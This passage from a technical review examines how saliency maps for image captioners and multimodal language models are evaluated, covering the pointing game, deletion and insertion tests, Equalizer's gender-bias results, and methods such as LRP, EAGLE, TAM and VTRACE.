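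Equalizer cut the error on the balanced set from 19.30% to 8.10%, and the share of women described with the wrong gender from 34.11% to 12.99%. About half of the second improvement came from correct gender words and half from neutral ones. For men, the share described correctly fell by 16 points, almost all of it replaced by neutral words. The losses reward this shift to neutral words, which is reasonable when the person is a distant figure in a helmet. But a good part of the drop in error comes from using neutral words more often, which doesn't require the captioner to be any better at recognising women.

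Resampling the data hardly helped. Burns and colleagues suggest that balancing the numbers of men and women overall still leaves them unbalanced among images of individual objects, such as umbrellas. The Confident Loss alone produced most of the improvement, with an error of 10.10% on the balanced set. The error for the Appearance Confusion Loss alone was 17.40% in the conference version of the paper and 13.90% in the other published version, both well above that figure.

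The gains also varied by object. In their supplement, Burns and colleagues report that the error fell from 30.3% to 17.6% on images with umbrellas and from 27.7% to 18.1% on images with kitchens. On images with snowboards it rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.1%, while the captioner with only the Confident Loss did better, at 3.1%. The starting error on snowboard images was probably low because "man" is usually the right answer for COCO's snowboarders, and this left little room for improvement.

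### The pointing game

Lower error does not reveal where the evidence came from. To find out, Burns and colleagues used the pointing game, a test that counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside the correct outline. They ran it on the balanced set:

1. Feed the captioner the image and the human caption up to the word "man" or "woman".
2. Compute a map for that word. They made one map with Grad-CAM on the encoder's last convolutional layer, which has an 8 × 8 grid. They made another by occlusion, with black squares of 32 × 32 pixels on a 10 × 10 grid and the word's log-probability as the target score.
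3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and find its highest point.
4. Count a hit if the point lies inside the outline of a person, and a miss otherwise.

The score is the percentage of hits:

| Captioner | Grad-CAM: women | men | all | Occlusion: women | men | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 22.6 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary loss | 39.8 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
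| Resampled data | 37.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 | 48.5 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| Gender words weighted ×10 | 43.3 | 36.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 43.9 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| Confident Loss only | 48.1 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 51.1 |
| Equalizer | 49.9 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 |

Equalizer has the highest score in every column with both kinds of map, although the two kinds work in different ways. Its lead over ordinary training is more than ten points with both, too large to put down to chance on 1,000 images. Differences of two or three points are less reliable, because the two rows of random points for women come from the same 500 images and still differ by 2.5.

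The maps behind this table are for words in human captions, including gender words that the captioner would not have generated. Burns and colleagues say that model-generated captions gave the same trends, but do not report those scores.

They also recorded what the peak fell on when it missed the person. For each kind of object, they divided the number of images in which the peak fell on it by the number of images that contained it. Peaks fell on umbrellas, benches and suitcases more often for women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas more often for men. The average gap between the genders shrank from 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.08 with Equalizer. These differences are in some ways better evidence than the hit rate, because noise alone should not shift peaks towards umbrellas for one gender and trucks for the other. Differences in composition could still produce such a gap, for instance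 if umbrellas fill more of the frame in photographs of women.

### Training and testing on the same kind of outline

Equalizer's training and testing both used person outlines, but from different images, so the captioner could not have memorised the answers. However, the Appearance Confusion Loss trains the captioner to make neither gender word more likely than the other once the person is painted out, and an occlusion map measures how blacking out part of the person affects a gender word. A higher occlusion score is therefore close to a check that the training worked.

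The results for the captioner with only the Confident Loss counter this objection, because it achieved most of Equalizer's gain over ordinary training without using outlines. It achieved about two thirds of the gain when measured with Grad-CAM, where it scored 43.8%, and about three quarters when measured with occlusion, where it scored 51.1%.

However, the scores do not follow the errors closely. The captioner trained with gender words weighted ten times as heavily had an occlusion score of 49.8%, within four points of Equalizer's, but made twice as many gender errors on the balanced set (16.30% against 8.10%).

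Equalizer also looks less successful in a test that doesn't use maps. Burns and colleagues painted out the people in the test images and counted the gender words in the captions. A captioner that doesn't infer gender from the scene should write male and female words equally often. Equalizer wrote male words 1.98 times as often as female words, compared with 3.45 times with only the Confident Loss and more than that with ordinary training. The remaining preference may come partly from the prefix or the scene, and partly from the painted area, which keeps the outline of the person's hair and clothes.

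### What counts as a good score

Even the peak of Equalizer's map missed the person in about half the images. Whether that is a poor result depends on the score a method could get without using any information about the captioner. A random point scores 21%, but always choosing the center of the image would probably score higher, because photographers tend to put people there.

Ramanishka and colleagues tested this with a method called caption-guided saliency. It works like occlusion in reverse, since it keeps one region and removes all the others. Their encoder turns a photograph into an 8 × 8 grid of 64 feature vectors, and a recurrent network reads these row by row before the decoder writes the caption. To score region $i$ for word $w$, the method feeds in only that region's vector, keeps the prefix fixed, and measures how much information about the word has been lost:

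$$\text{Loss}_i(w) = -\log q_i(w)$$

where $q_i(w)$ is the word's new probability. A region that makes the word likely by itself has a loss near zero. The program reverses the sign and rescales the values to run from zero to one, and for a phrase such as "a small boy" it first adds up the losses of the words.

When a beard and a snowboard are each enough for "man", covering one leaves the word likely because the other is still visible. Keeping only one of them visible can reveal that it is enough by itself. This method fails when a word needs two regions together, as "riding" needs both a person and a board.

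The researchers scored the maps on Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around everything that the human captions mention:

| Phrases about | Random point | Centre of the image | Caption-guided saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 26.8% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| People | 31.8% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Animals | 24.0% | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| Clothing | 15.1% | 39.7% | 36.0% |

Always choosing the centre of the image did almost as well as the maps overall, and better on people. Burns and colleagues compared their maps only with random points. On Flickr30k Entities, the centre hit people about twice as often as a random point did. If the same ratio held for their COCO images, the centre would score about 43%, which is higher than the ordinarily trained captioner's Grad-CAM score and about the same as its occlusion score. This estimate is rough, because boxes are larger than outlines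 and the photographs differ. Testing the centre on the COCO images would have settled the question with almost no extra work. The increase from ordinary training to Equalizer is more reliable evidence than either score alone, because both captioners were given the same photographs.

Ramanishka and colleagues did better on a measure that uses the whole map, the share of its total brightness that falls inside the box. Their maps averaged 47.3%, against 32.5% for a uniform map and 38.7% for the attention maps of an earlier captioner. They followed the earlier study in cropping each image to its center, which raises every method's score.

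Their most telling example for spurious correlations is a video of a skier that the model captioned "a woman is skating on the snow". The map for "skating" highlighted the snow and little of the skier, which they suggest could explain the mistake. A score based on the skier's outline would count this map as a failure, although it may have correctly shown why the model chose the wrong word.

Small targets also tend to score lower because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using a brain tumour classifier with an 8 × 8 grid, like that of Burns and colleagues. Pituitary tumours covered an average of 1.41% of the scan, or about 0.9 of a grid cell, and Grad-CAM's peak hit them 1.3% of the time. It hit meningiomas, which covered about three cells, 46.9% of the time. Adding a 30 × 30 grid to their own method raised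 its hit rate on pituitary tumours from 7.3% to 27.7% without changing the classifier.

They estimate that a finer grid stops helping once the target covers about four cells. On an 8 × 8 grid, four cells are 6% of the image, and many of COCO's snowboarders are smaller than that. Some of Equalizer's misses may therefore come from the coarse grid and not from what the captioner relied on. By contrast, in a set of everyday photographs where the objects filled 44.4% of the image on average, Grad-CAM's peak fell on them 89.0% of the time. Hit rates from datasets with different object sizes are therefore not comparable.

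### COCO-GB and guided attention

A balanced number of men and women does not balance the objects around them. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang and colleagues measured the imbalance of each object as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n(\text{object, men})}{n(\text{object, men}) + n(\text{object, women})}$$

where $n$ counts the images that contain the object and have the given label. A value of 0.5 means no imbalance. COCO's training images average 0.65 over 80 kinds of object, and 90% of the objects appear more often with men. The researchers then made two new divisions of COCO, called COCO-GB. For the first, they picked 500 test images of each gender in such a way that the average fell to 0.52. For the second, they rearranged the training and test images so that the test images show the rarer pairings, such as women with skateboards.

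Seven captioners that looked acceptable on the usual test images, with an average gender error of 7.7%, averaged 12.1% on the first of these sets. The three with ordinary attention modules gave women the wrong gender 22.6% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the two without attention. An attention module produces a map as part of captioning, but in this comparison it did not make the captioner rely on the person. Two captioners that received features from an object detector gave women the wrong gender least often, 9.1% of the time.

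Tang and colleagues then trained a captioner to move its own attention, a method they call guided attention:

1. The captioner describes the image, and the program saves the attention map for the gender word.
2. The program removes the regions with high attention from the image.
3. The captioner describes what is left. Training rewards it for matching the human caption with the gender word made neutral, so that "woman" becomes "person".

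If the attention was on the woman's appearance, the neutral caption still fits what remains of the image. If it was on a laptop, the caption mentions an object that is no longer there, so the loss is high. Training therefore pushes the attention for gender words away from objects that the rest of the caption mentions. This version uses no outlines. A second version also penalises attention outside the person's outline, for the 10% of training images where the researchers supplied one. A third captioner was trained with only the outline penalty.

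The scores below are for images of women. "Attention on the person" is the share of total attention that falls inside the person's outline. The pointing score uses the highest point of the attention map.

| Captioner | Women given the wrong gender | Attention on the person | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 25.1% | 25.5% | 64.8% |
| Gender words weighted ×10 | 26.4% | 26.7% | 66.2% |
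| Outline penalty only | 21.1% | 30.0% | 67.2% |
| Guided attention | 16.9% | 27.4% | 67.2% |
| Guided attention and outline penalty | 13.1% | 32.5% | 67.8% |

Guided attention reduced the errors substantially, and the outlines reduced them further. The attention scores are much less informative. The captioner with only the outline penalty has the same pointing score as the one with only guided attention and puts more attention on the person, but it gives more women the wrong gender. Weighting the gender words ten times as heavily improved both attention scores but made the errors slightly more frequent. The error halved between the first row and the last, while the pointing score changed by three points.

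The table also shows that a map can peak on a person even when most of the attention falls elsewhere. With ordinary training, the peak is on the woman in 64.8% of the images, but she receives only 25.5% of the attention. In the balanced set of Burns and colleagues, random points hit women 22.6% and 25.1% of the time, which suggests that women cover about a quarter of such images. If that holds here, the captioner gave women hardly more attention than they would have received if it were spread evenly across the image.

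On the second split of COCO, guided attention reduced the error rate for women from 28.3% to 18.0% but raised the rate for men from 4.9% to 10.7%. The paper does not include attention scores for that split, so it is unclear whether they would have indicated the increase for men.

Researchers now apply the same idea to multimodal language models. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with a loss that steers attention towards the annotated target, and in its examples both the answers and the attention maps improve. *Saliency-R1* uses the alignment of saliency maps as a reward. Such training may well improve a model, but researchers can then no longer use the map to test whether the answer depends on the target, because the trained map would fall on the target either way.

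### Matching the names of regions

Outlines exist only for datasets that someone has annotated. Cornia and colleagues avoid them by comparing words with words. At each step of a caption, their program finds the region with the highest attribution, and an object detector supplies its name. The score for a noun $w_t$ is its similarity to that name, or to the name of the top region at one of the $\delta$ preceding steps if that fits better:

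$$g_t(\delta) = \max_{t-\delta \,\le\, \tau \,\le\, t} \text{sim}(w_t, c_\tau)$$

Here $c_\tau$ is the name of the top region at step $\tau$, and the similarity comes from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with related uses lie close together. The GroundingScore is the average over all nouns. In one caption, the map moved to the skis one word before the captioner generated "skis", so the score was 88.8% with $\delta = 0$ and 100% with $\delta = 1$. In another, the captioner generated "city" while the top region was a single building, and no value of $\delta$ brought the score to 100%.

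Allowing for a delay is useful because a captioner may process an object before it generates the word. But the score cannot fall as $\delta$ grows, because each extra step gives the noun another chance to match.

The choice of map affects the result more than one would like. These are the scores at $\delta = 0$ for three transformer captioners on COCO's test images:

| Captioner | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
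|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.95 | 67.02 | 79.22 |
| SMArT | 79.83 | 72.28 | 80.66 |
| M² Transformer | 80.23 | 71.29 | 74.98 |

M² Transformer ranks best of the three captioners by the plain gradient and worst by integrated gradients. The captioners and captions are the same in each column, so the differences in ranking come from the maps. A claim that one captioner is better grounded than another should therefore hold for several kinds of map, as the claim for Equalizer does.

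The score is also poor at catching gender errors. The GloVe embeddings of "man" and "woman" are close together, so the score drops only slightly when a captioner writes "man" and the detector labels the top region "woman".

For multimodal language models, Li and colleagues also used outlines, but compared them with the whole map. They split each map into bright and dark areas with an automatic threshold, then divide the overlap between the bright area and the outlined object by the total area the two cover. A second score rewards maps that stay dark for words such as "is" and "the", because bright patches on such words are false alarms. However, a method can do well on this score by leaving everything dark. One attention-based method scored 96.5% on these words and 5.74% on objects. The object score covers only nouns that match the name of an outlined object, so it leaves out hallucinated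 words, which have no outline and are the ones a reviewer most needs to understand.

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares maps with the model's own answer instead of a human outline. It asks a multimodal model to point to something described in words and measures how close each map comes to that point. Attention maps did no better than chance, even from the best of the model's 36 layers, because most of the attention went to a few visual tokens unrelated to the text. Occlusion did better than chance. This comparison is at least about the model rather than an annotator's view of the image, but a model that points to the snowboarder correctly may still rely on the board when it writes "man".

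### Why landing on the object is neither necessary nor sufficient

A map can highlight the right object without reflecting what the model relies on. The clearest case is the brain scans, where LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did best at the pointing game among the existing methods that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested. It scored 30.7%, against 19.9% for Grad-CAM. They then replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers, so that it could no longer classify anything. LayerCAM's maps hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92 between old and new, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. LayerCAM was finding tumours largely from the structure of the scan, and would have found them even if the classifier had learned nothing.

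Even a map that depends on the model can mislead. Its peak can fall on the person, whose shape supports "man" and "woman" equally, when the model chose between the two words based on the snowboard. The person's outline also includes clothing, so a peak inside it could be on the face or on a tie.

A faithful map also doesn't have to land on the object. If a captioner wrote "man" because of the snowboard, a faithful map marks the snowboard, which counts as a miss in the pointing game. Something similar may have happened with gliomas, which are tumours with indistinct edges. They cover nearly as many grid cells as meningiomas, but the maps concentrated on them much less. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect that the classifier used the swelling around the tumour, which is sensible medical evidence but lies outside the outline. They did not test this by altering the scans.

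The difficulty is that a hit rate depends on the captioner and the map together. Suppose that a captioner relies on the person in a share $r$ of the images and on something else in the rest. Let $a$ be the chance that the peak lands on the person in the first group, and $b$ the chance that it does so in the second. The hit rate is then

$$h = r\,a + (1 - r)\,b$$

With Grad-CAM, the hit rate $h$ was 0.37 for ordinary training and 0.475 for Equalizer. If $b$ is 0.21, the rate for random points, and the maps are good ($a = 0.9$), the captioner relied on the person in 23% of the images with ordinary training and 38% with Equalizer. If the maps are mediocre ($a = 0.6$), the figures are 41% and 68%. Both pairs of figures fit the same hit rates, so the hit rates alone are not enough to determine how often Equalizer still used the wrong evidence.

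The comparison between the captioners is more reliable, because Equalizer scores higher by the same factor, about 1.7, in both cases. However, it assumes that the maps are equally accurate for both captioners. If $r$ had stayed at 41% and training had only improved the maps, raising $a$ from 0.6 to 0.86, the hit rate would have risen by exactly the same amount. The drop in gender errors makes that explanation unlikely for Equalizer, but this evidence comes from the captions, not the maps.

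## Removing the highlighted pixels and words

Researchers can also check a saliency map against the captioning model itself by removing the regions the map ranks highest and measuring how far the word's score falls. If the map for "man" peaks on the snowboard, painting out the snowboard should make "man" less likely. The test doesn't need outlines drawn by people, so a map that marks the wrong evidence can still do well if the model relied on that evidence.

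### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two usual forms of the test. For one word of a caption, the deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map.
2. Replace the top few percent with a fill, such as flat grey, and run the captioner again with the same prefix.
3. Record the word's probability, replace the next few percent, and continue until nothing of the picture is left.
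4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area means that the probability fell early, so the map put influential pixels first. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. If $x_{-q}$ is the picture without its top-ranked fraction $q$ and $x_{+q}$ contains only that fraction, the scores for word $w$ are

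$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(w \mid x_{-q}, y_{<t})\,dq, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 p(w \mid x_{+q}, y_{<t})\,dq$$

Suppose a picture has four equal regions and the word "man" starts at a probability of 0.8. Removing the snowboard first lowers it to 0.3, and removing the person next lowers it to 0.2. If the person is removed first, the probability falls only to 0.7, and removing the snowboard next lowers it to 0.2. In either order, removing the third region lowers it to 0.1 and removing the fourth doesn't change it. The average over the four steps is 0.175 for a map that ranks the snowboard first and 0.275 for one that ranks the person first. Lower is better on the deletion test, so the map that ranks the snowboard first scores better, even though it scores worse on the pointing game.

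Petsiuk and colleagues also make their maps by altering pictures. They mask many copies of a photograph at random, and each pixel's value is the model's average score over the copies in which that pixel stays visible. One such map showed that a classifier had mistaken a black sheep for a cow. Like occlusion, the method needs only the model's output.

Li and colleagues' main objection is that the model writes a different text once the picture changes. Keeping the prefix fixed, as in step 2, addresses this. Li and colleagues also consider the number of runs impractical for multimodal language models.

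### The LRP study of two captioners

Sun and colleagues ran simpler versions of these tests on two recurrent captioners trained on COCO, Ada-LSTM and MH-FC. Ada-LSTM has a single attention module with a gate that sets how much each word draws on the text instead of the picture, and MH-FC has eight attention heads. Multimodal language models have since replaced both designs, but this is one of the few studies of captioners that test the picture and the earlier words separately.

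To test the maps over the picture, they divided it into 8 × 8-pixel patches and added up the map's values in each. They filled the 20 patches with the highest totals with the average of the training images, let Ada-LSTM write a new caption, and checked whether it still contained the explained word. Twenty patches cover only 2.6% of a 224 × 224-pixel picture. Across 9,645 object words, filling the patches chosen by LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation removed the word most often, ahead of filling those chosen by the coarser attention maps.

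The good result for guided backpropagation is a reason to doubt the test. That method's maps depend little on the word being explained, so they are unlikely to isolate the evidence for that word. They mark strong edges, and masking those probably harms many words at once. Counting how often the same mask also removed the caption's other objects would show whether the damage was specific to the explained word. The captioner could also generate a new sentence, so some words may have disappeared because the rest of the sentence changed.

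The test of earlier words avoids that second problem. Sun and colleagues kept the picture, deleted the three earlier words with the highest scores, and measured the new probability of the target word. For the target word "field" in "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", deleting "sitting", "in" and "a" leaves "A red fire hydrant in the grass". They tested only target words after the sixth position, so that there was enough text to delete from. For Ada-LSTM, this gave 3,710 object words and 11,686 stop words (grammatical words such as "the").

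Deleting the words highlighted by LRP and the gradient methods lowered the probability more often, and by more, than deleting words at random. LRP did best on both counts. Deleting words can make a sentence ungrammatical, which can itself lower the probability, but random deletions do this too, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the scores identify influential words.

In a third experiment, they measured location, using about 4,700 correctly named objects for each captioner. The score is the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the object's box:

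$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} \max(E_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i,j} \max(E_{ij}, 0)}$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the relevance of a pixel. LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation generally scored as well as attention maps or better. MH-FC scored higher than Ada-LSTM, but the researchers made a separate map for each of its eight heads and kept the best score. That choice would raise the average even if its heads were no more accurate.

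Little of LRP's negative relevance fell inside the box, unlike Guided Grad-CAM's. If LRP's negative relevance marks evidence against a word, words for objects that are not in the picture should receive more of it than words for objects that are.

### Hallucinated words

Sun and colleagues tested this idea on Ada-LSTM, this time trained on Flickr30K, whose vocabulary is less balanced than COCO's. They took the 20 most frequent object words, such as "dog", "man" and "shirt", and collected 715 cases in which the model hallucinated one of them and 1,027 in which it used one correctly. They reduced each word's map to one number and checked whether correct words had higher numbers than hallucinated ones.

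They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher number than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Number taken from the map | LRP | Grad-CAM | Attention | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.560 | 0.439 | 0.462 |
| Median | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.531 | 0.432 | 0.465 |
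| Maximum | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

The best result is an AUC of 0.602, from LRP's 5% quantile, the value that 5% of the map's pixels fall below. It ranks a correct word above a hallucinated one in about 60 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The captioner's own gate scored 0.6005 without any map. With this many words, chance alone can shift an AUC by about 0.01, so the difference of 0.0017 is too small to be meaningful. The 0.602 is also the highest of 20 results on the same words, so it is probably an overestimate. A reviewer could not use a measure this weak to decide whether a particular word is hallucinated.

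Part of the reason may be that captioners hallucinate in more than one way. In five of the six examples that Sun and colleagues show, the map for the hallucinated word is mostly negative, which suggests that the model predicted the word from the text even though the image counted against it. In the sixth, the captioner wrote "A man holding a banana in his hand" for a picture of a man with a yellow frisbee. The frisbee has positive relevance, so the model appears to have mistaken it for a banana. Low relevance can help identify words predicted from the text, but it misses visual mistakes because their maps look like those for correct words.

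This distinction is more useful than the AUC because the two faults need different fixes. Training on photographs of yellow frisbees might fix the visual mistake but would do little about a mistake that comes from phrasing patterns. A reviewer could confirm the diagnosis by painting out the frisbee while keeping the prefix "A man holding a". If the probability of "banana" collapses, the frisbee was the cause. The study does not establish how common each kind of hallucination is.

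### Fine-tuning with relevance

Sun and colleagues also used LRP to train captioners to hallucinate less:

1. The captioner writes a caption. For each word that is not a stop word, LRP divides the word's score among the features that enter the last layer.
2. A program scales these relevances to lie between −1 and 1 and adds 1, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 2.
3. The program multiplies the features by their weights, and the last layer computes new word probabilities from them.
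4. Training compares the new probabilities with the human caption. One version gives this loss and the ordinary loss equal weight.

The weights amplify features that supported the chosen word and weaken those that opposed it. If the word is wrong, amplifying the features that supported it presumably increases the loss, and training then corrects those features most.

They fine-tuned eight captioners on each dataset for one epoch and trained copies of them in the ordinary way for one epoch. They measured mean average precision on the 20 or 25 most frequent object words. On Flickr30K, all eight captioners improved, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. On COCO, five improved and three became slightly worse, for an average gain of about half a point.

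The captions as a whole did not improve. CIDEr, which scores a caption's agreement with human ones, fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, usually by less than two points but by about four for two of the COCO captioners. For most of the captioners, captions improved for pictures whose human captions contain rarer words and tended to get worse for the others. The study left out recall, so some of the gain in precision may come from captioners avoiding words they might get wrong.

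These gains are not evidence that LRP's heatmaps are right. The fine-tuning passes relevance through the last layer only and never reaches the pixels.

### EAGLE

For multimodal language models, Chen and colleagues turned the logic of deletion and insertion into a way of making maps. Their method, EAGLE, divides the picture into regions of similar colour, 64 in the main experiments, and looks for a small set that is both sufficient and necessary for the chosen word. For a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $V$, the objective for one word is

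$$F(S) = p(w \mid S, y_{<t}) + \big(1 - p(w \mid V \setminus S, y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is high if the model still predicts the word from $S$ alone. The second is high if removing $S$ makes the word unlikely. The program first picks the region with the highest $F$, then the region that gives the highest $F$ when added to the first, and so on until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, it compares 2,080 sets. It uses no gradients, so it needs far less memory than gradient methods, but mapping one COCO caption took 4 to 13 minutes.

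The results below are for words in captions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated for COCO images. LLaVA-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, iGOS++ is another gradient-based method, and TAM is the Token Activation Map. The pointing score uses object outlines.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 14.3% | 24.5 |
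| iGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 59.6% | 53.1 |
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 40.6% | 4.9 |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 73.8% | 435.6 |

EAGLE's lead on the first two measures is almost guaranteed, because its search optimises the same quantities. The first term of $F$ is the height of the insertion curve, and the second is one minus the height of the deletion curve. An experiment on whole captions confirms this. Removing the second term worsened the deletion score from 0.460 to 0.525 but barely changed insertion, while removing the first lowered insertion from 0.701 to 0.618 but barely changed deletion.

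Chen and colleagues consider this useful because a direct search indicates how good an attribution could be. Their pointing score is more independent evidence, since the search never uses outlines, but the score measures where the highlighted pixels are, not how much the model relies on them.

To score a word's dependence on the picture, EAGLE reveals the regions in ranked order, as the first section described, and adds up how far the word's probability rises above its lowest value:

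$$I_w = \sum_{r} \Big( p(w \mid \pi_{:r}, y_{<t}) - \min_j p(w \mid \pi_{:j}, y_{<t}) \Big)$$

where $\pi_{:r}$ is the set of the first $r$ regions. A word whose probability stays flat gets a score of zero and counts as driven by language.

The score takes its lowest value only from pictures with at least one region visible. If a word has a probability of 0.1 without the picture and 0.9 from the first visible region onwards, its curve is flat and it scores zero, even though it depends heavily on the picture.

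The algorithm in the paper's supplement also uses a different formula, which adds up how far the probability falls below its highest value. Suppose one word has probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 as four regions appear, and another has 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The formula above gives them scores of 2.4 and 0.8, while the supplement's formula gives 0.8 and 2.4. Because the two formulas can rank words in opposite order, anyone comparing words by score needs to know which one was used.

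The method may be most useful to a reviewer for explaining hallucinations. Chen and colleagues took questions that the models had answered wrongly from RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. They ranked regions by their effect on the correct answer and removed the misleading ones until the model changed its answer. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected more than twice as many answers as the best competing method. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. This is the same kind of error as the banana mistake, but here the researchers tested the suspected cause by removing it. The procedure needs the correct answer in advance, so it can explain known hallucinations but can't find new ones.

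### Removing the context's share

Li and colleagues start from a much faster kind of map, made with a technique called the logit lens, which needs no gradient. In a multimodal language model, each visual token's last-layer state has the same form as the state that predicts the next word, so multiplying it by the output matrix gives a logit for a word such as "fork" at each place in the picture.

In one of their examples, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, because the model has already written "plate". They found that words with related meanings generally have similar maps. TAM subtracts the shared part:

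1. Make a logit-lens map for every earlier word in the prompt and the caption.
2. Average these maps, with more weight on words that are closely related to the current one. Earlier copies of the same word get no weight.
3. Multiply the average by the factor that makes it fit the current map best, subtract it, and set negative values to zero.
4. Smooth away isolated bright spots.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* makes two changes in a method called ERCR. It averages maps from three sizes of the same picture, so the result depends less on where the boundaries between visual tokens fall. It also reverses the weighting in step 2, giving more weight to earlier words that are less related to the current one, because their maps are less likely to contain evidence that the two words share.

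With Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO, ERCR raised the combined outline score from TAM's 39.1 to 44.5. This score rewards maps that overlap named objects and stay dark for grammatical words. In the paper's deletion test, which used a fixed prefix, removing the top 30% of pixels divided the probability of an object word on average by about 11 with ERCR's maps, about 9 with TAM's, and 7 with plain logit-lens maps. These improvements are real but modest, and without a random ranking for comparison it is hard to tell how good the plain maps were.

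The subtraction can remove evidence of a spurious correlation. Suppose a model writes "The snowboard belongs to a man" and chose "man" because of the board. The maps for "snowboard" and "man" are both bright on the board, and TAM and ERCR may treat that overlap as interference and remove it. Li and colleagues call their procedure causal inference, but it never changes the picture or the text, so it cannot distinguish leftover brightness from a cue that two words share. In ERCR's maps of outlined objects, the subtraction removed 83% of the brightness outside the outline, but also more than half of the brightness inside it. Comparing the maps before and after the subtraction would at least show the reviewer what was removed.

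### Evidence that passes through earlier words

TAM and ERCR try to remove the influence of earlier words from a map, while other methods trace that influence back to the image. In the first section's example, the snowboard makes "man" more likely, and "man" then makes "his" more likely. Suppose the snowboard's direct contribution to "his" is 0.1, its contribution to "man" is 0.6, and the contribution of "man" to "his" is 0.7. The path through "man" adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the snowboard's total contribution to "his" is 0.52, about five times its direct contribution.

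*Tracing the Evidence* does this for all paths at once. Its method, VTRACE, fills a matrix $W$ with the direct contribution of every token to every later token, as estimated from attention. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the paths with two steps, multiplying again gives those with three, and the sum has a closed form:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

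Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. In one example, a model's answer depended on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest path alone, and second by the sum of all paths.

On six visual reasoning benchmarks, leaving out the indirect paths lowered the average insertion score for image tokens from 0.631 to 0.578 and worsened the deletion score from 0.327 to 0.362. VTRACE does not optimise these scores directly, so its result is stronger evidence than EAGLE's. However, the tests did not include captioning. They also kept the model's response fixed, so they do not show whether removing a region would have changed an earlier word and, through it, a later one. To check this, a researcher would have to replace "man" with "woman" in the prefix and measure the effect on "his".

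VTRACE also divides the credit between picture and prompt. It masks the picture, the prompt and then both, and records how far the response's log-probability falls each time. If the drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the picture's share of the credit is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

If masking the picture causes a drop of 3, masking the prompt a drop of 1, and masking both a drop of 5, the formula attributes 3.5 to the picture and 1.5 to the prompt. It splits the extra drop of 1, which comes from their interaction, equally between them. But it relies on masking the whole picture at once, which Chen and colleagues consider unreliable.

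Methods that trace paths tend to discard negative influence. VTRACE keeps only positive contributions, as does *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which traces credit through text alone. That paper acknowledges that negative values can be informative but argues that they make the totals unstable, because signs alternate along a path and effects cancel. It also scales the contributions to each word so that they add up to one. A word that the model would have written almost regardless of its input is therefore assigned the same total contribution as a word that depended on one detail.

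### Seven maps on one multimodal model

*Saliency-R1* compares seven kinds of map on 1,000 COCO images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The target is the model's whole response, and the score is the response's average log-probability, scaled so that the original image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights features by the output layer's weights instead of by gradients.

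| Map | Deleting 5% | Deleting 15% | Deleting 30% | Restoring 5% | Restoring 15% | Restoring 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 | −0.1 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 16.0 |
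| Grad-CAM and CAM | 86.2 | 82.4 | 78.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 28.0 |

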